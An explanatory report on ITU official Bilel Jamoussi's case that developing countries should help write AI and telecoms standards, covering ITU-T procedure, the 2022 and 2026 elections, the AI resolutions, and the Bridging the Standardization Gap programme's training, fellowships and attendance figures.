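# Bilel Jamoussi on AI capacity building and developing countries' access to standards-making

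## Who Bilel Jamoussi is and how the ITU makes standards

Bilel Jamoussi is a Tunisian computer engineer and international civil servant. He is Deputy Director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB) in Geneva. The TSB is the secretariat of ITU-T, the part of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) that develops technical standards. The ITU is the United Nations agency for digital technologies. It began in 1865 as a union for coordinating telegraph traffic and now has 194 member states, along with more than 1,000 companies and universities. Jamoussi argues that developing countries must help write technical standards, including those for artificial intelligence, and must have people with the skills to use them.

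A technical standard is a written specification that lets equipment from different makers work together. Two phones can exchange a video because both follow the same published rules for compressing it. The ITU calls its standards Recommendations, and they are voluntary unless a country writes them into law or regulation.

### From Nortel to Geneva

The best source for the dates of Jamoussi's career is a CV that the ITU's then Secretary-General sent to member states in 2022, when Jamoussi was standing for election (Zhao (2022), in *Candidacy for the Post of Director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB)*). He was born in Sfax in 1967 and earned three degrees at Pennsylvania State University, the last a doctorate in 1995. By then he had joined Nortel, the Canadian maker of telecommunications equipment, as a systems and software engineer in Ottawa. From 1999 to 2009 he directed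 the company's standards work from Massachusetts. According to his campaign material, he spent 15 years as a director of standards, but by the CV's dates he spent about ten, after five years as an engineer.

He came to standards from industry, where companies send engineers to committees so that the final text suits what they can build. He holds 23 US patents and edited RFC 3212, an internet standard on how routers set up fixed paths for data. One Nortel project was more relevant to his later subject. According to Telecom Review Africa's *Dr. Bilel Jamoussi*, an interview from his 2022 campaign, he represented Nortel in One Laptop per Child, a scheme to provide cheap computers to schoolchildren in developing countries. He led work there on wireless mesh networking, in which each laptop passes on its neighbours' traffic. The method later became a standard of the IEEE, the engineers' association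 that develops the standards used in Wi-Fi.

Jamoussi joined the ITU in 2010 as chief of the department that runs ITU-T's committees, now called the Study Groups and Policy Department, and he still heads it. His official ITU biography, *Bilel JAMOUSSI*, credits him with organising three of the assemblies that set ITU-T's work (Hammamet in 2016, Geneva in 2022 and New Delhi in 2024) and with co-founding the AI for Good Global Summit, which he also manages. AI for Good, which began in 2017, is the ITU's AI programme and annual meeting in Geneva.

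The ITU's biography and the World Economic Forum's speaker profile, *Bilel Jamoussi*, on a page with a 2026 copyright line, both list him as Deputy Director. Both predate the November 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, the meeting of member states held every four years that is the ITU's highest authority. The conference did not vote on his job because, according to the ITU's guide to the process, member states elect only the Secretary-General, the Deputy Secretary-General and the directors of three bureaux, while deputy directors are staff. The director he works under won a second term in Doha, so the elections gave no obvious reason for a change.

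### How a Recommendation comes about

The work starts with the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA), which Jamoussi has organised three times. Every four years, it decides which study groups ITU-T will have and what each will work on, and appoints their leaders. A study group is a standing committee of experts from the membership that drafts Recommendations in one technical area. Each group splits its area into numbered topics, called Questions, and an expert called a rapporteur runs the discussion of each.

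A study group's work depends on contributions from its members. A contribution is a written proposal to begin a new standard, supply text for one, or change an existing draft. A proposal for new work must also list members who commit to working on it, so a delegation that has a good idea but no allies needs to find some first. The experts debate the contributions, and an editor combines what they accept into a single draft, which they debate and revise at later meetings. This process can take a year or several years.

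The groups work by consensus: they revise a text until nobody maintains an objection, and they very rarely vote. A delegate who has read the draft and brought alternative wording can change it substantially, whatever the size of their country, while an absent member has no effect on it.

Recommendations are approved by one of two routes, and the great majority take the faster one, set out in Recommendation ITU-T A.8. When the study group considers a draft mature, it gives its "consent". The TSB then posts the text online, and members have four weeks to comment. The draft becomes a Recommendation if nobody raises more than a typographical point. Otherwise, the experts revise it and either put it through a further review or take it back to a study group meeting.

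The slower route is for texts with regulatory or policy implications. The TSB consults all the member states, and at least 70% of those that reply must agree to let the study group decide. The text then passes only if no member state opposes it at the meeting. A government can therefore stop a politically sensitive Recommendation even if it did not help draft it. But most Recommendations deal with ordinary technical matters, where silence for four weeks counts as assent, so a ministry with no engineer following the drafts may well learn of a standard only after its approval.

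Each country then decides what to do with the Recommendation. A regulator may copy it into licence conditions or equipment import rules, or a ministry may require it in public purchasing. Often the standard spreads without government action, because manufacturers build to it and operators buy what the manufacturers sell.

### Who takes part, and at what price

Governments take part as member states. Companies and other organisations may join as sector members, with access to all the study groups, or pay less to join as associates, which work in just one. Universities have their own category. Anyone else can attend as part of a national delegation if the government agrees.

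Each member state chooses how many units of contribution to pay. Japan, the second-largest payer after the United States, pays for 30 units, or 9.54 million Swiss francs, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *ITU電気通信標準化局長に尾上誠蔵氏が再選 2030年末まで2期目* (2026). That makes a unit 318,000 francs. The poorest countries may choose as little as a sixteenth of a unit, or just under 20,000 francs a year. In the early 2020s, the ITU's fees for companies from developed countries started at 31,800 francs a year for a sector member of ITU-T, while an associate paid 10,600. A university paid 3,975, or half that in a developing country.

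These sums are not large for a government. The main expense is probably the salary of an engineer who can follow a draft for two or three years, along with the flights to Geneva.

Officials such as Jamoussi have no vote in this process. Under the ITU's Convention, even the elected Director of the TSB takes part in study groups and assemblies only as an adviser, and the members decide what a Recommendation contains. Jamoussi described a similar role in the candidacy paper that Zhao circulated, where he listed his duties as advising chairs and delegates, helping them reach consensus, organising conferences and recruiting new members. The main exception is numbering, where the TSB assigns certain international codes to network operators under rules the members have written. Jamoussi counted some politically sensitive allocations among his achievements.

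The secretariat has some influence because its staff brief newcomers, advise the chairs and run the programmes that help poorer countries attend. They can make it easier for a Tanzanian engineer to submit a contribution, but they cannot submit one for her or make the other delegates accept it.

### The 2022 election

In 2022 Jamoussi, a member of the ITU's appointed staff, sought the elected post of TSB Director as Tunisia's candidate. Telecom Review Africa reported that Arab communications ministers had endorsed him in Riyadh in 2019, and the African Union's executive council had done so in 2021.

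He set out three priorities in an election interview, ITU News Magazine's *Bilel Jamoussi* (2022). He wanted to help members reorganise the study groups. He also wanted to "strengthen inclusive standards" through Bridging the Standardization Gap (BSG), an ITU-T programme he already led that aims to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in standards work. Finally, he wanted to speed up the ITU's modernisation, with more hybrid and fully virtual meetings.

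As his second priority, Jamoussi promised to streamline the transfer of new standards and expertise to projects in developing countries, which would help those countries use standards once they are written. The priority doesn't include helping them write standards, though he mentioned that elsewhere in the interview, in his list of past achievements. He said little about AI, mentioning it as a technology that could spread benefits widely and as a source of better office tools for the bureau.

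Tunisia's case for Jamoussi was partly about geography. In the nomination letter, excerpted by Telecom Review Africa, communications minister Nizar Ben Neji wrote that no African or Arab had led the standardization bureau in the ITU's 157 years, and that for the past 32 its directors had all come from the Asia-Pacific or European regional groups. ITU election records support the recent part of this claim. Malcolm Johnson of the United Kingdom won re-election to the post in 2010, as did Chaesub Lee of South Korea in 2018. The complaint does not apply to the whole ITU, however, since Brahima Sanou of Burkina Faso was elected at the same 2010 conference to lead the development bureau, which helps poorer countries build networks (ITU, 2010).

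Member states voted in Bucharest on 30 September 2022, and one round settled it. The official count from ITU (2022) was:

| Candidate | Country | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Seizo Onoe | Japan | 93 |
| Bilel Jamoussi | Tunisia | 65 |
| Thomas Zielke | Germany | 21 |

Onoe needed 90 votes and got 93. Even if all of Zielke's supporters had switched to Jamoussi, he would have had only 86. Jamoussi's actual total roughly matches the number of ITU member states in the African Union and the Arab League, which is about 65 when countries in both are counted once. The ballot was secret and some states were absent, so the match may be a coincidence, but there is little sign that he won many votes beyond the regions that had endorsed him.

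The election result wasn't a verdict on inclusive standards either, because the candidates differed in many other ways. Jamoussi ran as the insider, who would "not need to go through a newcomer's learning curve". Onoe had spent his career in the Japanese telecoms group NTT, where he was chief standardization strategy officer. In *Acceptance speech*, he called himself an outsider to the ITU and described this as a kind of diversity.

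### Doha, November 2026

Onoe stood again in Doha, this time unopposed, and won on 13 November 2026. 日本時事新聞 noted that neither the ITU nor the Japanese government gave a vote total when announcing the result. His second term runs from January 2027 to December 2030. By then, the run of Asia-Pacific and European directors that Tunisia complained about will have lasted 40 years.

Africa's larger loss was in the development bureau, where Nele Leosk of Estonia defeated the director, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, who was elected in 2022. Alexander (2026), a former US official who welcomed the results overall, called this "a stunning upset" in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*. The other three posts went to Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States, re-elected as Secretary-General, Adel Darwish of Bahrain as her deputy, and Eric Fournier of France at the radiocommunication bureau. When Zavazava's term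 ends at the end of December 2026, no African will hold any of the five elected posts, though the Arab states will have one official, Darwish.

The change at the development bureau is relevant to Jamoussi's plans because in 2022 he proposed working through that bureau and the ITU's regional offices to get standards used in developing countries.

African governments still hold 13 of the 48 seats on the ITU Council, according to allAfrica's *Tanzania Re-Elected to Global Telecoms Governing Body* (2026). Tunisia was among the countries that won another term, as allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026) reported. The Council oversees the agency between conferences and deals with budgets and policy, but it does not draft Recommendations. The ITU limits its directors to two terms, so Onoe cannot stand again for the post Jamoussi sought, and the next conference, due in 2030, will have to choose a new director.

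## Why he says developing countries must help write AI standards

Shortly before the New Delhi assembly of October 2024, an interviewer asked Jamoussi why countries that make no telecoms equipment should help write standards for it. He answered, in Developing Telecoms' *Setting the standard*, that if developing countries stay away, the standards will miss their requirements and inventions, and that a country that had no part in the drafting will struggle to put the standards into practice. He was talking about telecommunications standards in general, but went on to apply the argument to AI.

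### What the drafters miss

Jamoussi said that if only 40 developed countries take part, the work misses the requirements of "the other 180". The ITU has 194 member states, as he had said earlier in the interview, so the remainder would be 154. The error barely affects his argument because the 40 was hypothetical. By his own count, 140 countries had registered for New Delhi.

His case is largely commercial. He said that about 2.4 billion people were still offline and that they live in developing countries, which makes those countries the growth market. A manufacturer that never hears from them will design for the wrong conditions. For instance, an engineer who has always had reliable electricity may not consider how a base station should behave when the power fails every afternoon.

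His example of an invention is M-PESA, the Kenyan service that lets people without bank accounts send money by phone. It is better evidence that developing countries invent things than that their absence from standards-making does harm. The Kenyan operator Safaricom launched M-PESA in 2007, and Jamoussi dates the ITU's work on digital financial services to 2014, so the ITU was years late in taking up an idea that mattered a great deal to poorer countries. But M-PESA grew very large in the meantime without an ITU standard for mobile money. The delay may still have done harm, because an early standard might have let customers of rival services pay each other sooner, but Jamoussi did not make that argument.

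### Whether a country can use a standard it did not help write

Jamoussi said that a country that did not take part in developing a standard "would not be able to implement it". Taken literally, this is wrong, as his own examples show. He said in the same interview that more than 90% of internet traffic runs over optical fibre that follows ITU standards. About 80% of traffic is video, which uses a compression standard that the ITU developed with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). People in countries that did not help develop these standards use them every day, because the equipment has them built in.

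A few sentences later he made a milder claim, that implementation "becomes a lot easier" when experts have sat through the arguments between large and small companies and know why the text came out as it did. This is plausible for standards that require a public body to do something. The ITU's indicators for smart cities, for example, require a city to collect 130 data points, which no equipment maker can do for a ministry. Jamoussi said the exercise in Burkina Faso lets the minister see which data nobody is collecting. But a country can learn this by using a standard it did not help write, and he did not compare countries that took part in drafting with those that stayed away.

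Many AI standards are more like the city indicators than the fibre standards. If a regulator wants to apply a standard for testing diagnostic software, somebody has to decide which patients to test the software on and what error rate is acceptable. So the milder claim probably fits AI better than it fits most of the telecoms standards the ITU is known for.

### Extending the argument to AI

Jamoussi told Developing Telecoms that developing countries are still working out how to use AI and worry that it is widening the digital divide. He said the assembly would give them something that all countries and the private sector had approved, which would "increase the safety of AI".

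Universal approval is a weak guarantee of safety because it shows only that no government objected. That is useful to a small country that fears having rules imposed on it, but it doesn't show whether the technical content works. The assembly also doesn't approve the standards themselves. Most go through study groups on a faster approval route, where a government can "approve" an AI standard that none of its staff has read.

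He was more concrete about safety in a podcast that Mukherjee summarised for the American Bazaar. The ITU, ISO and IEC are working on standards for watermarking and verifying images and video, so that people can detect deepfakes. With such a standard, one company's software would be able to recognise a picture marked by another's.

At a policy summit in Zurich in 2024, Jamoussi said that products from different makers need detailed specifications before they can work together, but that the first step in AI is often to agree on a glossary. Guidelines and more detailed frameworks can follow. According to Zheng, in *Navigating AI Standards*, agreement is difficult because countries differ greatly in technological readiness and in the risks they face. Governments that cannot yet agree on rules may still agree on definitions. Jamoussi's sequence gives developing countries a further reason to take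 part early, while terms are being defined, because whoever defines "AI system" or "high risk" settles much of what later rules will cover.

### His advice to African governments

In a 2025 interview, Bizimungu, business editor of the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, asked Jamoussi how African countries could do more than receive policy support. Jamoussi pointed to the African Union's 2024 AI strategy and to existing organisations such as Smart Africa, and suggested adding a continental body devoted solely to AI governance, research and innovation, which he said could harmonise national policies. He did not say who would fund it or what powers it would have. Such a body could support standards work by employing specialists whom a single ministry cannot afford and by helping governments prepare joint proposals. African states already submit joint proposals to ITU conferences through their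 regional telecommunications union.

He also wanted Africa to have more computing power and data of its own. He said local organisations have little money, and that commercially available computing and the datasets needed to build AI for African languages are scarce. He put Africa's share of the world's computing and data storage capacity at 1%. Standards cannot fix these shortages directly, since even with a standard for documenting a Hausa speech dataset, someone still has to record the speech.

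Bizimungu then asked whether AI policies might become merely symbolic. Jamoussi's answer was to set clear objectives, timelines and performance indicators, and to review progress regularly. A 2026 index of responsible AI suggests that the worry is well founded. According to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, 55 countries have frameworks that address children's rights in AI, but only 27 of them show evidence of implementation. Similarly, 47 countries have frameworks on cultural and linguistic diversity, and few of these require developers to use diverse data or adapt their systems to local conditions.

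### The figures behind the AI divide

Bizimungu introduced the interview by saying that 118 countries had not participated in any global discussions on AI governance, a figure he credited to an ITU report. The figure comes from the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of an advisory body to the Secretary-General, though an ITU report may well have repeated it.

The advisory body picked seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted the countries that were parties to each. According to the United Nations, seven countries were parties to all of them and 118, mostly in the global South, were parties to none. One of the initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, which other countries cannot simply join. The advisory body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, all of which came from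 forums where developing countries have seats.

So 118 countries were not parties to any of seven particular initiatives, a much narrower finding than Bizimungu's. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, a summary of the launch, had already described the 118 less precisely, as "missing altogether". The claim is also out of date as a statement about talks, since all 193 UN member states took part in the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The advisory body did not count participation in standards committees, so its figure cannot show how many countries are absent from the drafting that concerns Jamoussi.

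Computing capacity is better evidence of a divide. Onoe (2026) wrote in *AI for Good 2026* that only 32 countries have data centres specialised for AI. He also wrote that developing countries other than China have half of the world's internet users but less than 10% of its data centre capacity, and that 90% of Africa's data is stored on other continents. Onoe gave no source or definition for these figures, but they point to a divide, as does Jamoussi's 1% figure for Africa.

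National AI policies are harder to count. Bizimungu reported in 2025 that over 80% of countries lacked one, which would mean that at most 38 of the ITU's members had one. That looks too low now, because 55 countries in the 2026 index had frameworks on children's rights in AI alone. But the index counted frameworks by topic, and a framework on one topic is not a national strategy, so we can't use the index to replace Bizimungu's figure.

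### Whether the ITU is the right forum

A government could accept Jamoussi's whole argument and still send its experts to a body other than the ITU, which is a telecommunications agency. The ITU's members adopted their first plenipotentiary resolution on AI, Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies*, in 2022. They told the agency to work on AI related to telecommunications, "within its mandate and core competencies", and noted that others, including a joint committee of ISO and IEC, were already developing AI standards.

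That joint committee's subcommittee on AI, SC 42, covers much of what matters for safety. Jamoussi moderated a panel in May 2024 at which the heads of ISO and IEC described its work, as recorded in Digital Watch's *Harmonizing High-Tech* (2024). SC 42's work includes guidance on unwanted bias, human oversight and explaining a model's output, along with a management standard that helps organisations handle AI risk. It also includes definitions, the step Jamoussi puts first. Onoe's examples of the ITU's own AI standards mostly applied AI to network management, video coding and energy saving.

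A developing country that wants a say in how the world defines AI risk may therefore need somebody on SC 42 as well as in an ITU study group. ISO works through national standards bodies, which are often separate from the ministry that deals with the ITU, so the country may have to find two sets of experts. ISO has the same difficulty with participation as the ITU. ISO's head, Sergio Mujica, told the panel that standards bodies must actively engage developing countries, not just invite them.

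At the 2024 assembly in New Delhi, ITU members disagreed about how far ITU's work on AI should extend. An Asia-Pacific draft, APT's *New Res (AI)*, proposed ITU-T work to ensure AI "safety and trustworthiness" in telecommunications. Its lead contact was at China Telecom, and other contacts were from India, Malaysia and Iran. A group of states around Russia submitted a separate proposal, as did Australia, Canada and the United States jointly. The assembly adopted Resolution 101 (ITU, 2024), whose title covers only AI "in support of" telecommunications and information technology.

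The Internet Society's *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024) noted that several proposals had been broader. Negotiators also kept out a new ITU Council working group on AI and an instruction to work on AI safety and trustworthiness, according to *WTSA-24*, a blog post by the internet research group DNSRF. Both organisations want the internet's existing standards bodies to keep their role, and DNSRF worried that the ITU would duplicate work under way elsewhere.

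The outcome fits poorly with Jamoussi's hope that the assembly's approval would make AI safer. Developing countries helped lead the push for safety work at the assembly but did not get it. However, DNSRF credits young delegates from South Africa and Brazil with steering the AI and cybersecurity resolutions to agreement, and the AI resolution includes a promise of technical guidance on implementing standards, particularly for developing countries.

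The study groups have covered more than the resolution's title suggests, because they work on what members contribute. In March 2025 the ITU adopted F.748.44, a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. A year later, ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counted more than 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in development, including some on security and identity for AI agents.

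### What Doha decided

The United States wanted a much tighter limit. Its proposal for Doha would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout Resolution 214 and barred the ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. This matched White House adviser Michael Kratsios's statement in February that the country "totally" rejects global AI governance (Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026)). EU ministers took a milder position in the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), asking the ITU to stay within its mandate and avoid duplication but backing its AI for Good work. African and Arab states also submitted changes, as did China, India and Vietnam jointly, and CircleID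 called these modest.

Gibson (2026) reported in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that the conference agreed to support international AI standards and to help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI. In *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications*, Arete News (2026) called this an expansion of the ITU's AI work. The amount of work may grow, but the published wording keeps it within the ITU's existing scope, since the standards are meant to make information and communication technologies more efficient and resilient.

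It is still unclear what happened to the American ban. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts, but the ITU has restricted the provisional text to authorised users, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The published list of priorities uses the term "AI" but does not mention AI governance, regulation or ethics.

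### Industry alliances and vendors

Industry may move the most important work on AI standards to other forums. In November 2026 ETSI, the European telecoms standards institute, signed a letter of intent with its South Korean and Japanese counterparts, TTA and TTC, to explore a global, industry-led alliance for AI specifications, according to Telecompaper's *ETSI to explore 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers*. Their model is 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks. Its partner bodies come from Europe, the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea, but none from Africa, Latin America or the Arab states. The letter covers only preliminary work. But if AI standards follow the same path, engineers will settle the details in a forum where most of the countries Jamoussi speaks for have no partner body.

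Critics worry that equipment vendors draft the ITU's own standards and that poorer countries, lacking experts to question the text, then adopt it as policy. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) offers the closest current evidence. It reports that a Chinese state-backed academy leads the effort to turn F.748.44 into a working test system, and that Chinese experts lead a new ITU group on AI in robots. The coalition behind another new group, on verifying the identity of AI agents, includes Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments.

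This evidence concerns who leads the work. Stokel-Walker names no poorer country that has written one of these standards into law, so this part of the worry remains a plausible risk. The risk is easiest to see with benchmarks. A model could score well on a test that contains no Swahili, and a ministry that relied on the score could buy the wrong system. Onoe's figures also count China as a developing country, so if developing countries' share of AI drafting grew, most of the added drafters could be Chinese.

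At the AI for Good summit in July 2026, Jamoussi argued that governments have struggled to agree on how to govern AI, and that technical standards give them the most workable place to start cooperating, Stokel-Walker reported. His colleague Tomas Lamanauskas, then the ITU's deputy head, said that binding global frameworks are essentially out of reach in the current political climate. Onoe argues that open standards give countries bargaining power, because few can build all their own AI and open standards let the rest choose whom to buy from.

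This is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for a treaty, but ISO, IEC and a 3GPP-style alliance would also produce standards. The ITU's advantage over them is that any member government can object to a draft, including one written by Huawei, though the government needs an engineer who has read the text to do so.

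## How the ITU helps developing countries take part in standards work

The ITU's members adopted Resolution 44 at their 2004 standardization assembly in Florianópolis, Brazil, as a plan for bringing in engineers who can read and challenge a draft standard. Every assembly since has revised it, most recently in New Delhi in 2024. The resolution sets the tasks of the Bridging the Standardization Gap (BSG) programme, which Jamoussi was already leading when he ran for Director in 2022.

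### The gap and the plan

ITU's *Resolution 44* (2024) lists five differences between developed and developing countries: their voluntary standards work, their mandatory technical regulations, their conformity assessment (testing whether a product meets a standard), the number of people they have with standards skills, and how effectively they take part in ITU-T. Only the last is about taking part in ITU-T. A country could send a delegate to every ITU-T meeting and still have no laboratory that can test whether an imported router meets the standards agreed there.

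The action plan has four programmes:

1. Strengthening the ability to write standards, through guidelines, training in ITU procedure and better tools for remote participation.
2. Helping countries apply standards, for instance with advice on test laboratories and on matching national standards to ITU ones.
3. Developing people, through courses, internships, fellowships and encouragement to stand for committee posts.
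4. Raising money for the rest.

The money comes from a separate line in the ITU's budget and from voluntary contributions by governments and companies. The members told the bureau to do much of the work "within available resources", so the plan commits the bureau to less than its length suggests. On the programme's current web page, *Bridging the Standardization Gap*, the ITU thanks one donor by name, Japan's communications ministry. Host countries sometimes pay too. In *Why ITU strives to be the world's most inclusive standardization platform*, an article from before 2020, Jamoussi thanked the United Arab Emirates for helping to fund a week of training and regional meetings in Dubai.

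The programme serves most of the world's countries with a small staff. The bureau's operational plan allocates about 12% of staff time to it from 2026 to 2029, and another 14% to workshops and other training (ITU, 2025). The 12% comes to 98 months of work in 2026, or about eight people working full time.

### Learning the procedure

Contribution clinics teach members how to prepare and submit written proposals for a meeting. They take place online, a week or two before the deadline for proposals. Study Group 13, which works on future networks, had training of this kind on 26 May 2026, four weeks before its June meeting, according to ITU's *Bridging the Standardization Gap (BSG) & newcomer training on Contributions* (2026). Newcomer sessions come later, in the first days of a meeting, when the chair or a secretariat member introduces the leadership and explains the current work.

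Clinics and newcomer sessions help people who don't know the rules. An engineer who sends a good idea in the wrong form, or to the wrong committee, can lose months. But a clinic two weeks before the deadline is too late for a regulator that has not yet collected data or consulted its operators, and it cannot supply the technical argument. A course on ITU procedure also does little about a lack of technical expertise. In the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *Proposed modification to Resolution 44* (2024), the region's governments named that lack as one cause of the gap, along with limited awareness of what standards are good for.

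Jamoussi's article describes a more ambitious course, a two-day simulation of an ITU meeting for 49 experts from 21 countries. He calls such courses "highly effective" but gives no figures on what the trainees did afterwards.

The bureau reports training attendance to the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group (TSAG), the committee that reviews ITU-T's work between assemblies and has Jamoussi as its secretary. According to the 2025 activity report (ITU, 2025), 288 people attended training from January to March, more than half of them at a single joint session in Geneva. The report breaks the total down by gender but not by country, so some of the 288 may well have come from rich countries.

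### Paying for the flight

Delegates from developing countries can apply for a fellowship, which is normally partial and covers either travel or a daily allowance. Their government must have paid its ITU dues and must approve the request. The bureau then considers the applicant's job, language skills, long-term commitment, leadership potential and past contributions, and tries to balance the awards by country, region and gender.

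The ministry still has to find the rest of the trip's cost and the engineer's salary. ITU's *Fellowship form SG5 October 2026* (2026) limits each person to one full award or two partial ones in a financial year. This spreads the money among more people, but it makes it harder to send the same person to successive meetings, which is how a delegate gets to know a draft. The dues condition also excludes countries in arrears, some of which probably need the money most. Giving credit for past contributions is a sensible test of seriousness, though it favours people who have already managed to get involved.

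The bureau receives about twice as many fellowship requests as it grants. It awarded 89 fellowships from 173 requests in the first half of 2024, and 71 from 162 requests from January to April 2025, so the share of requests granted fell from 51% to 44%. The 2025 figure may reflect a rush of requests, because nine study groups held their first meetings after the New Delhi assembly in those four months. Still, 71 fellowships is about eight per meeting at most. African delegates received 32 of the 71 fellowships, and delegates from Arab states received 16.

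### Language and distance

The ITU has six official languages, but it provides the least language help at the meetings where delegates draft texts. Resolution 44 calls for interpretation, when participants ask for it, at all plenary meetings of study groups and their working parties. But according to the programme's web page, the bureau normally provides it only at closing plenaries, where study groups take most of their decisions. The experts have usually settled the text before those plenaries begin.

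The bureau now uses machine translation to offer formal meeting papers in all six languages, so a Senegalese delegate can read a proposal in French before a meeting, though she will probably have to discuss it in English. Many finished standards are not translated. The bureau translates every Recommendation that goes through the slower approval route, but most take the faster one, and it translated only three of those between July 2024 and May 2025. In that period the ITU approved 381 new and revised Recommendations and related texts.

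Remote participation eliminates travel costs, and Jamoussi wrote that the ITU offers it for most meetings. Remote delegates can still face poor connections and awkward time zones, and they miss the corridor conversations where people often agree on wording.

There is also a dispute about how much remote delegates can do in plenary sessions. In January 2026, South Africa submitted two papers to TSAG, *Contribution on Participation in Plenary Deliberations and Decision-Making by Developing Countries* (2026) and *Proposal to revise ITU-T A Suppl. 4 (Guidelines for remote participation)* (2026). The second asked for changes that would help developing countries in plenaries. A TSAG working party forwarded revised guidelines at the end of that month, according to ITU's *(Draft) Report of the meeting of WP1/TSAG* (2026). Study Group 11 was following them by July.

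### Finding allies and organising at home

A regional group brings together members from one part of the world who follow the same study group. They discuss local problems and prepare joint proposals for that study group in Geneva. This helps a small country that has a good case but no allies. Someone still has to defend the proposal in Geneva to delegates who may not share the problem.

ITU-T had 26 regional groups in May 2025, eight of them for Africa. The activity report lists only eight of the 26 as having met since the previous July. They held six meetings, some of them joint, and three were entirely online. The New Delhi assembly, in the middle of this period, probably disrupted the calendar. No region had a group for Study Group 21, the new committee on multimedia, so a country with views on video standards had to raise them directly in Geneva.

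The ITU also encourages each country to set up a national standardization secretariat, an office that coordinates the country's standards work and its participation in ITU-T meetings. Without one, a ministry may not know what the country's regulator has told a study group, and the country can lose what a delegate has learned when she changes jobs. The bureau advises governments on setting up a secretariat, but they have to staff it themselves.

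Many governments also want more help using standards once they exist. In a proposal to amend Resolution 44, the African Telecommunications Union asked the bureau for more technical support in implementing standards across whole regions (ATU, 2024). Asia-Pacific members reported continuing trouble understanding and applying standards on newer technologies, including AI.

### Climbing the ladder

ITU staff describe a country's progress as a "standardization ladder". In *Bridging the standardization gap between developing and developed countries*, Clark (2024) put awareness and use of ITU standards on the bottom rung, followed by national training. Organisations then join ITU-T, attend its meetings and contribute to them. On the upper rungs, the country nominates experts for leadership posts, hosts meetings and contributes to the assembly.

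An invented example shows how the steps connect. The telecoms regulator of a small West African state wants to keep counterfeit phones off its networks and can assign one engineer, Awa, to the work. In the first year she takes the ITU's online training and runs a workshop for the country's two operators on the existing standards. She can attend ITU meetings as part of the national delegation, so the regulator doesn't need its own membership. In the second year she goes to a meeting of Study Group 11, which deals with counterfeit devices, and mostly listens. A partial fellowship pays for her flight, and the regulator pays for her hotel.

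Awa discovers that a draft would have operators block any phone whose identity number appears twice on the network. Thousands of people in her country have unknowingly bought cheap phones with copied numbers, and they would suddenly lose service. In the African regional group, she finds two neighbouring countries with the same problem, and together they write a contribution proposing a warning period before any phone is blocked. A clinic helps them with the format. When a manufacturer's delegate objects in the drafting session, Awa offers different wording, and the editor adds it to the text. Her government later nominates her as a vice-chair, and the next assembly appoints her. Once the ITU has approved the Recommendation, her regulator copies it into its import rules.

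All this might take five years, and it could fail at almost any point. Awa loses her fellowship if the finance ministry falls behind on the country's dues, and the regulator may have to start again if one of the operators hires her.

Burkina Faso is a real but less complete example. Jamoussi told Developing Telecoms that it hosted two regional groups in 2023, one on smart cities and connected devices and the other on the environment and electronic waste. Hosting is near the top of Clark's ladder, but a country can host without having completed the lower steps. Hosting lets local officials attend without flying, and the ITU's members noted in Resolution 44 that study group meetings in developing countries have "shown potential" to raise participation from the region. Jamoussi connected the smart cities meeting with Burkina Faso's use of the ITU's city indicators. He didn't mention any contribution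 from the country or any text it had changed, so his example is better evidence that Burkina Faso applies standards than that it helps write them.

### How many countries attend

In the same interview, Jamoussi said that "probably" 20 or 30 countries took part in the assembly when he joined the ITU in 2010, compared with 140 registered for New Delhi. More than 3,700 participants from 164 countries eventually took part in New Delhi, according to the bureau's performance report for 2024.

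The earlier figure is much less reliable. No assembly took place in 2010; the nearest were in Johannesburg in 2008 and Dubai in 2012. Jamoussi did not say which he meant or cite an attendance count. Twenty or thirty countries would also be a surprisingly low turnout for a meeting that decides who leads the committees. Attendance may well have grown, but his comparison is too imprecise to show by how much.

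Around the same time, twenty years after the members first adopted Resolution 44, he told Telecom Review Asia that "we're almost halfway through" the work of getting experts from all countries to take an active part. He gave no measure for this. If he meant attendance at the assembly, "halfway" is too low, because the 164 countries that attended make up about 85% of the membership.

Attendance can be very different at the study groups, which write the standards. Study Group 11's meeting in July 2026 drew 196 delegates from 42 countries, according to ITU's *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting (Geneva, 14-22 July 2026)* (2026). Those countries make up 22% of the membership, though the group's work on counterfeit phones matters a good deal to poorer countries. This is only one study group, and countries missing from it may attend others, but attendance at the assembly is clearly a poor guide to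 who is present for the drafting.

### Who shapes the text

The ITU's members acknowledged in Resolution 44 that developing countries take a growing part in study groups, but often do not help to draft proposals and join only for "the final approval and implementation stages". The 2022 version of the resolution had the same sentence, so it is not based on a new measurement. If it is right, many delegates arrive when they can still object to a text but have little chance to reshape it.

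According to *Closing the Digital Standards Gap*, a summary by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* also found that low- and middle-income countries remain underrepresented in international work on digital standards. This supports Jamoussi's view that too few of them take part. The ITU's own meeting papers offer some evidence on the separate question of whether those that do attend gain influence.

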